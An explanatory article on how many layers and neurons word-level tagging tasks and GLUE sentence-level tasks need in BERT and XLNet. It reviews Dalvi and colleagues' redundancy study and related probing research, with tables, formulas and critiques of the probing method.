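# How many layers and neurons word-level and sentence-level tasks need in BERT-style language models

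## What do layers, neurons and redundancy mean here?

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google released in 2018. It turns each word into a list of numbers, and a small program trained on those numbers can label each word or judge the sentence as a whole. BERT computes the numbers in stages, called layers. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) measured how many of these layers and numbers different tasks need, both in BERT and in a similar model, XLNet. Tasks that label every word, such as marking nouns and verbs, did well with numbers from a low layer but needed hundreds of them. Most tasks that give one label to a whole sentence needed a high layer, but often only a few tens of numbers.

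### One sentence through BERT

*On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019) uses the example sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA". BERT first splits such a sentence into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. It keeps common words whole but may split a rarer name such as "Netanyahu" into several pieces, in which case Dalvi and colleagues use the last piece to represent the word. BERT also adds a special token, [CLS], before the sentence and a separator after it.

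The embedding layer (layer 0) replaces each token with a vector of 768 numbers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes this vector as the sum of three stored vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair. The vector doesn't yet depend on the neighboring words, so "capital" starts out the same whether the text is about cities or money.

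BERT-base, the smaller of the two published versions and the one relevant here, has twelve more layers after the embedding layer. Each layer first uses attention to compute how relevant the other tokens are to each token, and mixes in information from them in proportion. A feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately, widening it to 3,072 numbers and narrowing it back to 768. So "capital" ends up with 13 vectors, one from the embedding layer and one from each of the twelve later layers, and the later vectors draw on the rest of the sentence.

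In this literature, a neuron is one of the 768 positions in a layer's output vector. BERT-base has 13 × 768 = 9,984 of them. This number doesn't depend on the length of the text; each neuron takes a new value for each token. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) state in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* that they use the word this way even when the vector is the output of a whole Transformer block. Elsewhere, "neuron" often means one of the 3,072 hidden units in each layer's feed-forward block, of which BERT-base has 36,864 in total. The two kinds of count can't be converted into each other.

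The [CLS] token passes through the same layers and also has a vector of 768 numbers at each one. Because the token doesn't stand for any word, its vector can represent the whole input.

### Frozen and fine-tuned models

BERT acquires its general abilities in pre-training, on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of these behind a placeholder, and trained the model to predict the originals. They also trained it to tell whether one passage really follows another. In *XLNet*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) instead trained their model to predict words in many different orders, without placeholders, so that over the course of training each position draws on context from both sides. XLNet's base version has as many layers and neurons as BERT-base, so the counts are comparable.

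There are two ways to use a pre-trained model on a new task. One is to freeze the model and train only a separate classifier on the vectors it produces. The other is to fine-tune it, which means adding an output layer and adjusting all the model's weights (110 million in BERT-base) on labeled examples of the task.

For the word-level tasks, Dalvi and colleagues took each word's vectors from the frozen model, while for the sentence-level tasks they fine-tuned the model on the task and took the [CLS] vector. Fine-tuning was reasonable, since Devlin and colleagues, who created BERT, note that the final [CLS] vector does not represent a sentence meaningfully before fine-tuning. But all the word-level tasks use the same frozen BERT, while each sentence-level task uses a BERT fine-tuned for it, so a difference between the two groups could come from the tasks or from the fine-tuning.

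### How a probe works

To find out what a set of neurons contains, researchers train a probe on it. The probe in the 2020 study is linear. It holds one weight for every pairing of a neuron with a label; to score a label, it multiplies each neuron's value by the matching weight and adds up the results, and the label with the highest score is its prediction. BERT's own weights stay fixed while the probe trains. Durrani and colleagues write the quantity that training minimizes as

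L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | wᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

where θ stands for the probe's weights and P(tᵢ | wᵢ) is the probability the probe gives to the correct label tᵢ of word wᵢ. The λ₁ penalty pushes weights toward zero and so favors a few focused neurons. The λ₂ penalty keeps weights small but lets groups of related neurons share the work. Because each neuron has its own weights, their sizes also give a ranking of neurons by importance.

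A probe can take one layer as its input, or all 13 joined end to end. Dalvi and colleagues call the score with all 9,984 neurons the oracle, and they compare the scores from smaller inputs with it.

Good accuracy means that a linear rule can recover the labels from the vectors, not that the model uses that information. Belinkov (2021) makes this limitation central to his critique in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. Part of the accuracy also comes from the probe itself. The probe for the task with the most labels (1,272) has about 12.7 million weights when it takes in all the neurons, and Dalvi and colleagues trained it on some 150,000 words. With that many weights, a probe can partly memorize which word goes with which label.

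*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorization. In a control task, every distinct word gets a random label, the same one at each occurrence, so a probe can only score well by memorizing. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe can score well on both. When Durrani and colleagues gave a part-of-speech probe all of BERT's neurons, it reached 96.0% with a selectivity of 14.5 points, so its accuracy on random labels was about 82%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for interpreting a probe's accuracy. Control tasks suit word-level tasks, but Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to build one for a property of whole sentences, so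 the sentence-level results in this comparison lack this check.

### The eleven tasks

Here is the example sentence with its labels for all four word-level tasks. Three of the columns come from Belinkov and colleagues, and the chunk column follows the rules in Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz (2000), *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task*.

| Word | Part of speech (POS) | Semantic (SEM) | Chunk | CCG |
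|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | NNP | PER | B-NP | `NP` |
| receives | VBZ | ENS | B-VP | `((S[dcl]\NP)/PP)/NP` |
| Netanyahu | NNP | PER | B-NP | `NP` |
| in | IN | REL | B-PP | `PP/NP` |
| the | DT | DEF | B-NP | `NP/N` |
| capital | NN | REL | I-NP | `N` |
| of | IN | REL | B-PP | `(NP\NP)/NP` |
| USA | NNP | GEO | B-NP | `NP` |

POS tags mark a word's grammatical class. For example, NNP marks a proper noun, VBZ a third-person present verb, and IN a preposition. Dalvi and colleagues' data contain 44 such tags.

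SEM tags, 73 in all, describe what a word contributes to the meaning. PER is a person, ENS an event in the simple present, REL a relation. Abzianidze and Bos (2017), in *Towards Universal Semantic Tagging*, designed them because POS tags miss such distinctions: "no" and "every" are both determiners, yet one negates and the other generalizes. (The example uses an older version of the tags. In the 2017 version a country is GPE, a geo-political entity.)

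Chunking divides the sentence into short phrases that do not overlap. B- marks the first word of a phrase and I- marks any later word, so "the capital" is one noun phrase. A prepositional chunk holds only the preposition, so "USA" begins a new chunk. The data have 22 chunk labels.

CCG, short for Combinatory Categorial Grammar, puts far more information into each label. The category `X/Y` marks a word that combines with a Y on its right to form an X, and `X\Y` marks one that combines with a Y on its left. *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017) gives "smile" the category `S\NP` because it needs only a subject, and "build" the category `(S\NP)/NP` because it also needs an object. In the example, "receives" combines with an object ("Netanyahu"), then with a prepositional phrase ("in the capital of USA"), then with the subject on its left, to form a declarative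 sentence. POS tagging treats "in" and "of" alike, but their CCG categories differ because "in" introduces a phrase that the verb requires, while "of" attaches to "the capital". CCG tagging is "word-level" only in the sense that each word gets one of 1,272 labels. To choose the right one, a tagger has to work out much of the sentence's structure, and Clark (2021), in *Something Old, Something New*, recalls an older description of the task as "almost parsing".

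The seven sentence-level tasks come from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built from existing datasets. The training set sizes are those in Dalvi and colleagues' data.

- SST-2: is a sentence from a movie review positive or negative? (67,000 examples)
- MRPC: do two sentences from online news mean the same thing? (3,700)
- QQP: do two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing? (364,000)
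- STS-B: how similar in meaning are two sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5? (5,700)
- MNLI: does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? (393,000)
- QNLI: does a sentence from Wikipedia contain the answer to a given question? (105,000)
- RTE: does one text entail another, yes or no? (2,500)

Five of the sentence-level tasks have two labels each. MNLI has three, although Dalvi and colleagues' appendix lists it as binary, and STS-B requires a numerical score instead of a label. The word-level tasks have 22 to 1,272 labels, so the two groups differ in the number of labels as well as the unit they label.

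### Four kinds of redundancy

Dalvi and colleagues distinguish general redundancy, which is overlap that exists regardless of the task, from task-specific redundancy, which is any part of the model that a particular task can do without. They measure both kinds for layers and for neurons, using a different procedure for each of the four combinations.

General redundancy between layers is similarity of output. Run the same text through the model and collect two layers' vectors in matrices X and Y, with a row for each word and a column for each neuron, every column shifted to an average of zero. The similarity is then

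CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. (CKA is the name of the measure, centered kernel alignment.) Rotating or uniformly rescaling a layer's vectors leaves the value unchanged, so two layers can score high without matching neuron by neuron. Neighboring layers do score high, except for the last pair.

General redundancy means that two neurons carry nearly the same information because their values are strongly correlated, either rising and falling together over a text or moving in opposite directions. Dalvi and colleagues define the distance between two neurons as one minus their absolute correlation, group nearby neurons, and keep one at random from each group. They could remove up to 85% of BERT's neurons this way before average accuracy across the tasks fell.

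For a given task, a layer counts as redundant if a probe on that layer alone keeps 99% of the oracle's accuracy. Two layers can pass this test and still represent the information quite differently.

To measure task-specific redundancy among neurons, Dalvi and colleagues rank the 9,984 neurons from all 13 layers by the probe's weights and look for the smallest top-ranked group that keeps at least 97% of the oracle's score. This group is the minimal neuron set. Every neuron outside it is redundant for the task, whether it repeats information in the set or is irrelevant to the task. A smaller set may exist, because testing every combination of neurons is infeasible.

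By these definitions, word-level tasks show more redundancy among layers than sentence-level tasks do, but less among neurons. Both can be true because the tests measure different things. The layer test counts the layers that could each do the task alone, and for word-level tasks many could. The neuron test counts the neurons left over after setting aside those the task needs, and word-level tasks need more. The tests are also separate, and a minimal neuron set may draw on any of the 13 layers. The same task can therefore need only a low layer in one test and hundreds of neurons in the other, without all those neurons being in the low layers.

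## How many layers does each kind of task need?

In BERT, the vectors from layer 2 are enough for tagging parts of speech, but deciding whether one sentence entails another requires those from layer 11. Dalvi and colleagues found this by training a separate probe on each of the 13 layers for each of the eleven tasks. They did the same for XLNet.

The probes are the linear classifiers described above, each trained for ten passes over the data with both elastic-net regularization strengths set to 0.00001. The word-level probes use word vectors from the frozen model, and the sentence-level probes use [CLS] vectors from fine-tuned models. A layer passes if its probe scores at least 99% of the oracle's score.

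The test sets differ a lot in size. The word-level tasks have between 47,000 and 226,000 test words. Dalvi and colleagues tested the sentence-level tasks on GLUE's official development sets because its test labels aren't public. Some of these sets are small: SST-2 has 872 sentences, MRPC has 408 pairs and RTE has 277 pairs.

### BERT's scores

The table gives BERT's scores in percent for a selection of layers. The last column takes all 13 layers into account.

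| Task | Oracle | Pass mark | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 95.2 | 94.2 | 89.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.4 | 95.1 | 2–12 |
| SEM | 92.0 | 91.1 | 81.5 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 2–12 |
| CCG | 90.1 | 89.2 | 70.0 | 86.6 | 89.6 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 90.2 | 4–12 |
| Chunking | 94.6 | 93.6 | 77.5 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 93.9 | 93.2 | 4–11 |
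| SST-2 | 90.6 | 89.7 | 50.9 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 90.1 | 8–12 |
| MRPC | 86.0 | 85.2 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 77.5 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 11–12 |
| MNLI | 81.7 | 80.9 | 31.8 | 45.0 | 61.8 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 11–12 |
| QNLI | 90.2 | 89.3 | 49.5 | 61.2 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 11–12 |
| QQP | 91.2 | 90.2 | 63.2 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 87.1 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 11–12 |
| RTE | 69.3 | 68.6 | 52.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 63.5 | 66.4 | 66.1 | none |
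| STS-B | 89.7 | 88.8 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 11–12 |

For POS tagging, the oracle labels 95.2% of the test words correctly, so a layer needs 94.2% to pass. The embedding layer already gets 89.6%, since many words nearly always have the same tag. Layer 1 reaches 93.1%, and layer 2 is the first to pass, with 95.3%. Accuracy peaks at 96.3% in layer 6 and falls to 95.1% by layer 12, but it stays above 94.2%, so all eleven layers from 2 to 12 pass.

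By contrast, MNLI, the three-way entailment task, does not reach its pass mark of 80.9% until layer 11. The embedding layer scores 31.8%, about what guessing yields with three labels. The score then rises at every layer, reaching 54.0% at layer 3, 71.6% at layer 6 and 79.8% at layer 9. Layer 10 falls 0.6 points short of the mark.

Probes for word-level tasks start with more information than probes for sentence-level tasks. At layer 0, a word's vector identifies the word, which is most of what a POS tagger needs. The [CLS] vector at layer 0 is the sum of three stored vectors that are the same for every input, so it holds no information about the sentence, and a probe that reads it can only give one constant answer. The scores are consistent with this. BERT and XLNet have exactly the same layer 0 score on SST-2, MRPC, QQP and RTE. On QNLI they score 49.5% and 50.5%, which add up to 100%, as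 they would if the two probes always gave opposite answers.

With one layer of attention, accuracy rises from 50.9% to 78.4% on SST-2 (classifying movie reviews as positive or negative) but reaches only 42.8% on MNLI (comparing two sentences). A finding in *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) likely explains the difference. Each BERT layer has twelve attention heads, which are attention computations that run side by side. The paper reports that some heads in the low layers spread their attention over so many words that their output is roughly a blend of all the word vectors. Such a blend would help a lot in separating good reviews from bad ones, because words like "dull" and "superb" affect it, but it would help much less in comparing two sentences.

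Dalvi and colleagues argue that the word-level tasks need fewer layers because they are basic to language and the relevant information is present throughout the network. They argue that the sentence-level tasks need more because these depend on long-range context, which only the higher layers have learned. The order within the sentence-level group fits this account fairly well. SST-2, the only task in the group that involves a single sentence, needs at least three fewer layers than any task that compares two texts.

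### How much depends on the pass mark

At least one individual layer of BERT beats the oracle on seven of the eleven tasks, even though the oracle's input includes that layer. The oracle's probe has 13 times as many weights to fit to the same training data, and Dalvi and colleagues note that very large inputs can hurt a classifier when data are scarce. The pass mark is therefore somewhat lenient for the word-level tasks, where the best layer beats the oracle by up to 1.8 points.

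If the threshold were raised to 99% of the best single layer's score, SEM tagging would need layer 4, and CCG tagging and chunking would need layer 6. POS tagging is too close to this threshold at layer 2 to tell whether it passes. No sentence-level task would pass before layer 8, so the gap between word-level and sentence-level tasks would be smaller but would remain.

The gap between word-level and sentence-level tasks also remains with a looser tolerance. At the 97% threshold that Dalvi and colleagues use for neurons, the word-level tasks pass between layers 1 and 3. The sentence-level tasks pass between layers 7 and 11, except RTE, which still doesn't pass at any layer.

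The first passing layer can still be misleading for an individual task. STS-B, the similarity task, first passes at layer 11, but its score jumps from 10.4 at layer 2 to 54.5 at layer 3 and 84.9 at layer 4. The score is a correlation with human ratings, so a constant answer gets zero. Layer 4 already reaches about 95% of the oracle's score, and the next eight layers add less than five points. MNLI improves much more gradually, yet both tasks have the same entry in the last column of the table.

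RTE's result is the weakest of the eleven tasks. Its best layer scores 2.9 points below the oracle, a difference of only eight correct answers out of 277 (184 instead of 192). The oracle's score on RTE also varies between 69.3% and 70.0% across the paper's experiments. This is too little evidence to conclude that RTE, unlike the other tasks, needs several layers at once.

### XLNet passes earlier

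In XLNet, POS and SEM tagging pass at layer 1, and CCG tagging and chunking at layer 2. The sentence-level tasks pass later, from layer 5 (QQP) to layer 10 (RTE). Across all combinations of sentence-level task and layer, 38 pass in XLNet and 15 in BERT. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that XLNet forms higher-level concepts earlier and then carries them through to the later layers.

Part of the difference comes from the pass marks. XLNet's oracle scores lower than a single layer on two tasks. It gets 78.9% on MNLI, where layer 8 alone gets 80.7%, and 87.2% on QQP, where layer 6 alone gets 89.9%. These low oracle scores make XLNet's pass marks easier to reach. No layer of XLNet would reach BERT's pass mark of 80.9% on MNLI.

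But the pass marks can't explain all of XLNet's lead, because XLNet also has higher raw scores than BERT at the same depth. At layer 7 it beats BERT by three to six points on six of the seven sentence-level tasks and practically ties on STS-B. If XLNet were judged against its own best layer, it would pass MNLI at layer 8 instead of 7, still well before BERT. The depth a sentence-level task needs therefore depends on the model as well as the task, but the order of the two groups of tasks is the same in both models.

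### Joining the lower layers

Dalvi and colleagues also used the layer test to build a classifier that needs less computation. They chose a layer at which to stop running the model, again with a tolerance of 1%. The classifier's input is all the vectors from layer 0 through that layer, joined end to end.

| Task | BERT: first single layer to pass | BERT: layers joined | XLNet: first single layer to pass | XLNet: layers joined |
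|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 2 | 0–2 | 1 | 0–1 |
| SEM | 2 | 0–2 | 1 | 0–1 |
| CCG | 4 | 0–7 | 2 | 0–2 |
| Chunking | 4 | 0–6 | 2 | 0–2 |
| SST-2 | 8 | 0–7 | 7 | 0–5 |
| MRPC | 11 | 0–11 | 8 | 0–8 |
| MNLI | 11 | 0–11 | 7 | 0–7 |
| QNLI | 11 | 0–11 | 7 | 0–7 |
| QQP | 11 | 0–11 | 5 | 0–5 |
| RTE | none | 0–12 | 10 | 0–10 |
| STS-B | 11 | 0–11 | 9 | 0–8 |

Word-level tasks use an average of 5.3 of BERT's 13 layers (counting the embedding layer), and sentence-level tasks use 11.6. In XLNet the averages are 2.5 and 8.1. The summary table in Dalvi and colleagues' paper has the two groups' headings swapped, so it lists 5.3 layers under the sentence-level tasks. The error is clear from the paper's appendix, which lists 3, 3, 8 and 7 layers for BERT's word-level tasks, an average of 5.25.

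On CCG, layer 4 alone passes with 89.6%, yet the procedure continues to layer 7, and the eight joined layers then score only 89.2%. Layer 7 by itself scores 91.9%. Joining layers can't remove information, so the loss must come from the probe. With 1,272 labels, a probe on one layer has about a million weights and a probe on eight layers has 7.8 million, but both are fitted to the same 150,000 words. The same thing happens with chunking on a smaller scale. The 5.3 figure is therefore a fair description of what this procedure selects, but it overstates how deep into BERT the word-level information lies.

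SST-2 probably needs a layer or two more than the table suggests. At the chosen depth, BERT's joined layers score 88.2% against an oracle of 90.6%, and XLNet's score 88.2% against 92.4%. Both losses are well over the stated 1%. Dalvi and colleagues tuned their choices on a held-out part of the training data but reported scores on the development set, which may be why a depth that looked sufficient during selection fell short.

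### How similar the layers are

Dalvi and colleagues separately measured how similar the layers are to each other, using the CKA formula given earlier. Each entry of XᵀY reflects how strongly one neuron in the first layer varies together with one neuron in the second. CKA is therefore 0 when no neuron in one layer has any linear relation to any neuron in the other, and its maximum is 1.

Dalvi and colleagues used CKA to measure the similarity between every pair of layers in the frozen models, on about 44,000 words of newspaper text. Neighboring layers were most similar low in the network, which suggests that each layer there changes its input only slightly. The last two layers, 11 and 12, were dissimilar, and they suspect this is because the last layer is specialized for the pre-training objective, predicting words.

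The word-level scores are consistent with that suspicion, especially in XLNet. Between layers 11 and 12, XLNet's chunking accuracy falls from 91.1% to 85.9% and its POS accuracy from 94.6% to 92.0%. BERT's scores on the four word-level tasks each fall by less than a point between the same layers.

Two layers can be very similar and still differ in how well they support a task. Neighboring layers are most alike in the low layers, where word-level scores also change fastest. BERT's chunking accuracy, for example, rises from 82.1% at layer 1 to 91.0% at layer 2. CKA adds up squared quantities, so the directions in which the vectors vary most dominate the result. A probe can do well using a direction with little variation, where a change barely affects CKA.

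### What the [CLS] vector can show in low layers

The difference in what the probe receives weakens the comparison between the two groups of tasks more than the pass mark does. At every layer, the probe gets the word's own vector for a word-level task but only the [CLS] vector for a sentence-level task. A low score at layer 4 on a sentence-level task could therefore mean either that the model hasn't yet computed the answer or that the relevant information is in the other words' vectors and hasn't reached [CLS].

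Ordinary fine-tuning gives the model no reason to move the information a task needs into [CLS] early, because the classifier that drives the training reads [CLS] only at the last layer. *DeeBERT* (2020), a method for letting BERT answer easy inputs before the last layer, uses nearly the same setup as Dalvi and colleagues. It fine-tunes BERT in the usual way, then freezes it and trains a classifier on each lower layer. The paper explains that without freezing, the layers would no longer be optimized solely for the last classifier. In the layer experiment, then, the training almost guarantees a pass at layer 12, so the informative result is how far below it the passes extend.

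Pre-training doesn't prepare [CLS] in the lower layers either. Clark and colleagues found that in most layers of frozen BERT, [CLS] spreads its attention about as widely as other tokens do. In the last layer it spreads its attention much more widely, with an entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to attending evenly to about 49 tokens. They attribute this to the pre-training task of predicting whether one passage follows another, which uses the final [CLS] vector. Gao and Callan (2021) go further in *Condenser*, calling [CLS] "dormant in many middle layers".

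To fix this, Gao and Callan gave BERT extra pre-training in which a small added network predicted hidden words. The network received the word vectors from layer 6, but the later layers could contribute only through their [CLS] vector, so BERT had to learn to put information there. After fine-tuning on only 500 pairs from STS-B, their model reached a correlation of 76.6, against 68.6 for ordinary BERT. With the full training set, the advantage shrank to about three points. They encoded each sentence separately, which relies on [CLS] more than the GLUE setup, where BERT reads both sentences together. "Dormant" also seems too strong a word for [CLS] in the models that Dalvi and colleagues probed. Its score on MNLI rises by more than 20 points between layers 3 and 8, so after fine-tuning at least, [CLS] picks up information throughout those layers.

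Fine-tuning changes the low layers very little, as Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then tested how well a probe could tell from the [CLS] vectors whether two neighboring words had been swapped. The probe's accuracy rose by 4.7 points on average in layers 7 to 12 and by less than 0.1 in layers 0 to 6. Fine-tuning on SST-2, a sentiment task, lowered it by 4.6 points in the upper layers and 1.0 in the lower ones. Evidence from frozen BERT should therefore be a reasonable guide to the low layers of fine-tuned models.

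*Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) compares two inputs for a probe at each layer of frozen BERT: the [CLS] vector and the average of all the other tokens' vectors. In every task, the probe predicts one label per sentence, and guessing would get 50% on the three tasks shown here. Accuracies are in percent, and the [CLS] values are calculated from the differences listed in the paper.

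| Layer | Swapped words: average | Swapped words: [CLS] | Swapped clauses: average | Swapped clauses: [CLS] | Verb tense: average | Verb tense: [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 55 | 57 | 55 | 88 | 85 |
| 3 | 84 | 65 | 60 | 58 | 88 | 86 |
| 6 | 90 | 82 | 71 | 69 | 89 | 90 |
| 9 | 91 | 87 | 76 | 78 | 89 | 89 |
| 12 | 89 | 87 | 72 | 75 | 89 | 89 |

For swapped words, probing only [CLS] badly underestimates how much information the low layers contain. At layer 3, a probe scores 65% on [CLS] and 84% on the average of the other vectors. The average comes within a point of its best score at layer 6, and [CLS] only at layer 9. Mohebbi and colleagues found that the probe relied mostly on the swapped words. Evidence of the error stays in those words' vectors, so it is included in the average but largely absent from [CLS] in the low layers.

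The results for the swapped-clause task (detecting when two clauses joined by a word like "but" are in the wrong order) are what Dalvi and colleagues would predict. Averaging hardly helps in the low layers, where a linear probe finds little information in either [CLS] or the average, and [CLS] is slightly better in the upper layers. Verb tense is also a sentence-level task by the definition used here, but a probe can read it almost immediately because it depends on the form of the main verb. How many layers a sentence-level task needs seems to depend on what the label is about, and the GLUE tasks happen to be about overall meaning.

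Mosbach and colleagues also found that averaging generally worked better than [CLS] across BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Fine-tuned models beat the frozen pretrained model with averaged vectors in only a few cases. Where fine-tuning raised the [CLS] scores, they think part of the gain came from [CLS] attending to more of the sentence rather than from new linguistic knowledge. In RoBERTa, the attention of [CLS] became markedly broader in the last three layers after fine-tuning through [CLS], but changed little after fine-tuning through the average.

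*Universal Text Representation from BERT* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested frozen BERT on tasks closer to GLUE's than these, including entailment, similarity and text classification. Its scores are scaled so that 100 is the best result of any system tested.

| Task group | [CLS], mean over layers | Averaged vectors, mean over layers | Averaged vectors, top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 72.4 | 89.3 | 88.8 |
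| Similarity | 34.1 | 84.5 | 82.2 |
| Text classification | 90.7 | 95.4 | 97.1 |

With averaged vectors, the top layer does slightly worse on entailment and similarity than the layers do on average. If all the scores are on the same scale, some lower layers must do better than the top one, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that low layers lack the context for such tasks. But this test was less demanding than the layer experiment, because Ma and colleagues compared BERT with other ways of turning single sentences into vectors, and a model fine-tuned to read both sentences together can do considerably better. Their results show that lower layers contain useful information about entailment, but not that a lower layer could match the oracle on MNLI.

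Work on early exits suggests the same. *ACL* (2026) trains BERT with a classifier at every layer and reports better results in the intermediate layers when each classifier first applies its own attention over all the tokens instead of reading [CLS] directly. Some of that gain may come from the extra computation, because the added attention layer does part of what BERT's next layer would have done.

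The layer counts for word-level tasks are therefore more reliable than those for sentence-level tasks. In a fine-tuned BERT, the MNLI answer can be read from the [CLS] vector by layer 11, but the information needed for that answer may be available several layers earlier. It is unclear how many layers earlier, because none of these studies probed averaged vectors at every layer of a fine-tuned BERT on the GLUE tasks.

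## Is linguistic information really in the lower layers?

A probe on layer 2 of BERT tags parts of speech as accurately as a probe on the whole model, but this doesn't mean that BERT stores the information in layer 2. "Located in a layer" has at least four meanings in this literature, and the answer for BERT depends on which one is used.

- The first sufficient layer is the lowest one whose probe comes within a set distance of a reference score. By Dalvi and colleagues' 99% rule, it is layer 2 for POS tagging and layer 4 for CCG tagging.
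- The best layer is the one whose probe scores highest. It is layer 6 for POS, while layers 7 and 8 tie for CCG.
- The average layer is a weighted mean of the layer numbers. The weights are either the shares of each layer in a trained mix or the improvement each layer brings. Weighted by improvement, it is about 1.8 for POS and below 3 for CCG, as calculated below.
- The source layers are those that the top-ranked neurons come from when one probe sees all the neurons at once. In BERT, that means every layer for both tasks, though the last layers contribute most for CCG.

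The choice between these hardly affects accuracy for POS tagging, where layer 6 beats layer 2 by only one point. For CCG tagging, layer 7 beats layer 4 by 2.3 points. Someone who wants to save computation needs the first sufficient layer, but all four measures would have to agree to show that the information is only in the lower layers.

### The order from parts of speech to coreference

The best-known evidence that BERT's layers follow a linguistic order comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). Older language-processing software tagged parts of speech first, then parsed the sentence, and only later worked out who did what to whom. Tenney and colleagues tested whether BERT had developed similar stages without being designed to.

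Tenney and colleagues kept BERT frozen and tested it with edge probing, which frames different tasks as labeling one span of words or a pair of spans. In "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", an entity probe labels "Pierre Vinken" as a person. A semantic-role probe takes that span and the verb, and labels the span ARG0, the one who joins. The other tasks were POS tagging, labeling the phrases of a parse, and coreference, deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. All five label or link parts of a sentence, so none is a sentence-level task like those in GLUE.

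They located each task in two ways. For the first, the probe reads a mix of all layers,

m = γ Σ s(ℓ) h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is a word's vector at layer ℓ, γ is a scaling factor, and the weights s(ℓ) are positive and add up to 1. Training sets the weights along with the rest of the probe. The center of gravity, Σ ℓ·s(ℓ), is then the average layer that the probe draws on.

The second way is cumulative scoring. It uses a series of probes: one reads only layer 0, the next a mix of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the last layer, L. If S(ℓ) is the score with layers 0 to ℓ, the expected layer is

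E = Σ ℓ · [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)] / [S(L) − S(0)]

where the sum runs from layer 1 to layer L. Each layer counts in proportion to how much it improves the score.

The scores in Dalvi and colleagues' layer experiment illustrate this formula if the best score of any single layer so far replaces the cumulative score. POS accuracy rises from 89.6% at layer 0 to 93.1% at layer 1 and 95.3% at layer 2, and eventually reaches 96.3%. More than half of the 6.7-point gain comes at layer 1, and the expected layer is about 1.8. For CCG tagging, 16.6 of the 21.9 points come in the first two layers, so the expected layer is between 1.7 and 2.8, although no layer before layer 4 passes the 99% test. A low expected layer therefore means that most of the improvement comes early, but the task may still need later layers to be solved.

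The two averages can also differ a lot when layers repeat information. Suppose layers 2 to 12 all supported a task equally well. A mix could weight them equally, which would put the center of gravity at 7, but the expected layer would be at most 2 because the later layers would add nothing new. Because BERT's layers overlap so much, the center of gravity is a poor guide to where information first appears.

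Tenney and colleagues found a consistent order, with POS tagging first, followed by parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference. This fits Dalvi and colleagues' explanation that tasks needing more context need higher layers. A word's part of speech usually depends on its neighbors, but the two expressions in a coreference pair can be far apart.

The order holds on average over many sentences, but individual sentences can break it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes identify the semantic role of "toronto" by layer 2 or 3, but its entity type changes from a place to an organization (the team) between layers 3 and 7. In a sentence beginning "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first label "today" as a common noun and a date. The part-of-speech label changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changes to organization in layers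 4 and 5. BERT can therefore revise a simple decision after starting on a harder one, which a strict pipeline could not do.

### Why the middle layers often score best

The best layer for a word-level task tends to be higher than the expected layer. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes on every layer of six frozen models, including both sizes of BERT. They used seventeen tasks covering single words and pairs of words. In the Transformer models, the best layer varied by task but was usually near the middle. In models built on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, it was consistently the first layer after the embeddings.

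In the Transformers, a weighted mix of layers also beat the best single layer on most tasks, so even the best layer usually lacks useful information that other layers contain. The gain is stronger evidence of this than a gain from concatenating the layers would be, because mixing keeps the probe's input the same size and adds only one weight per layer and a scaling factor.

Tasks vary widely in how much context they need. Liu and colleagues compared BERT with GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

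| Task | GloVe | BERT-base, best layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 90.5 | 97.0 | 6.5 |
| SEM | 80.9 | 93.7 | 12.8 |
| CCG | 71.6 | 93.7 | 22.1 |
| Chunking | 62.3 | 92.6 | 30.4 |

CCG tagging and chunking gain far more from context than POS tagging does, and they are also the two word-level tasks that pass at later layers of BERT.

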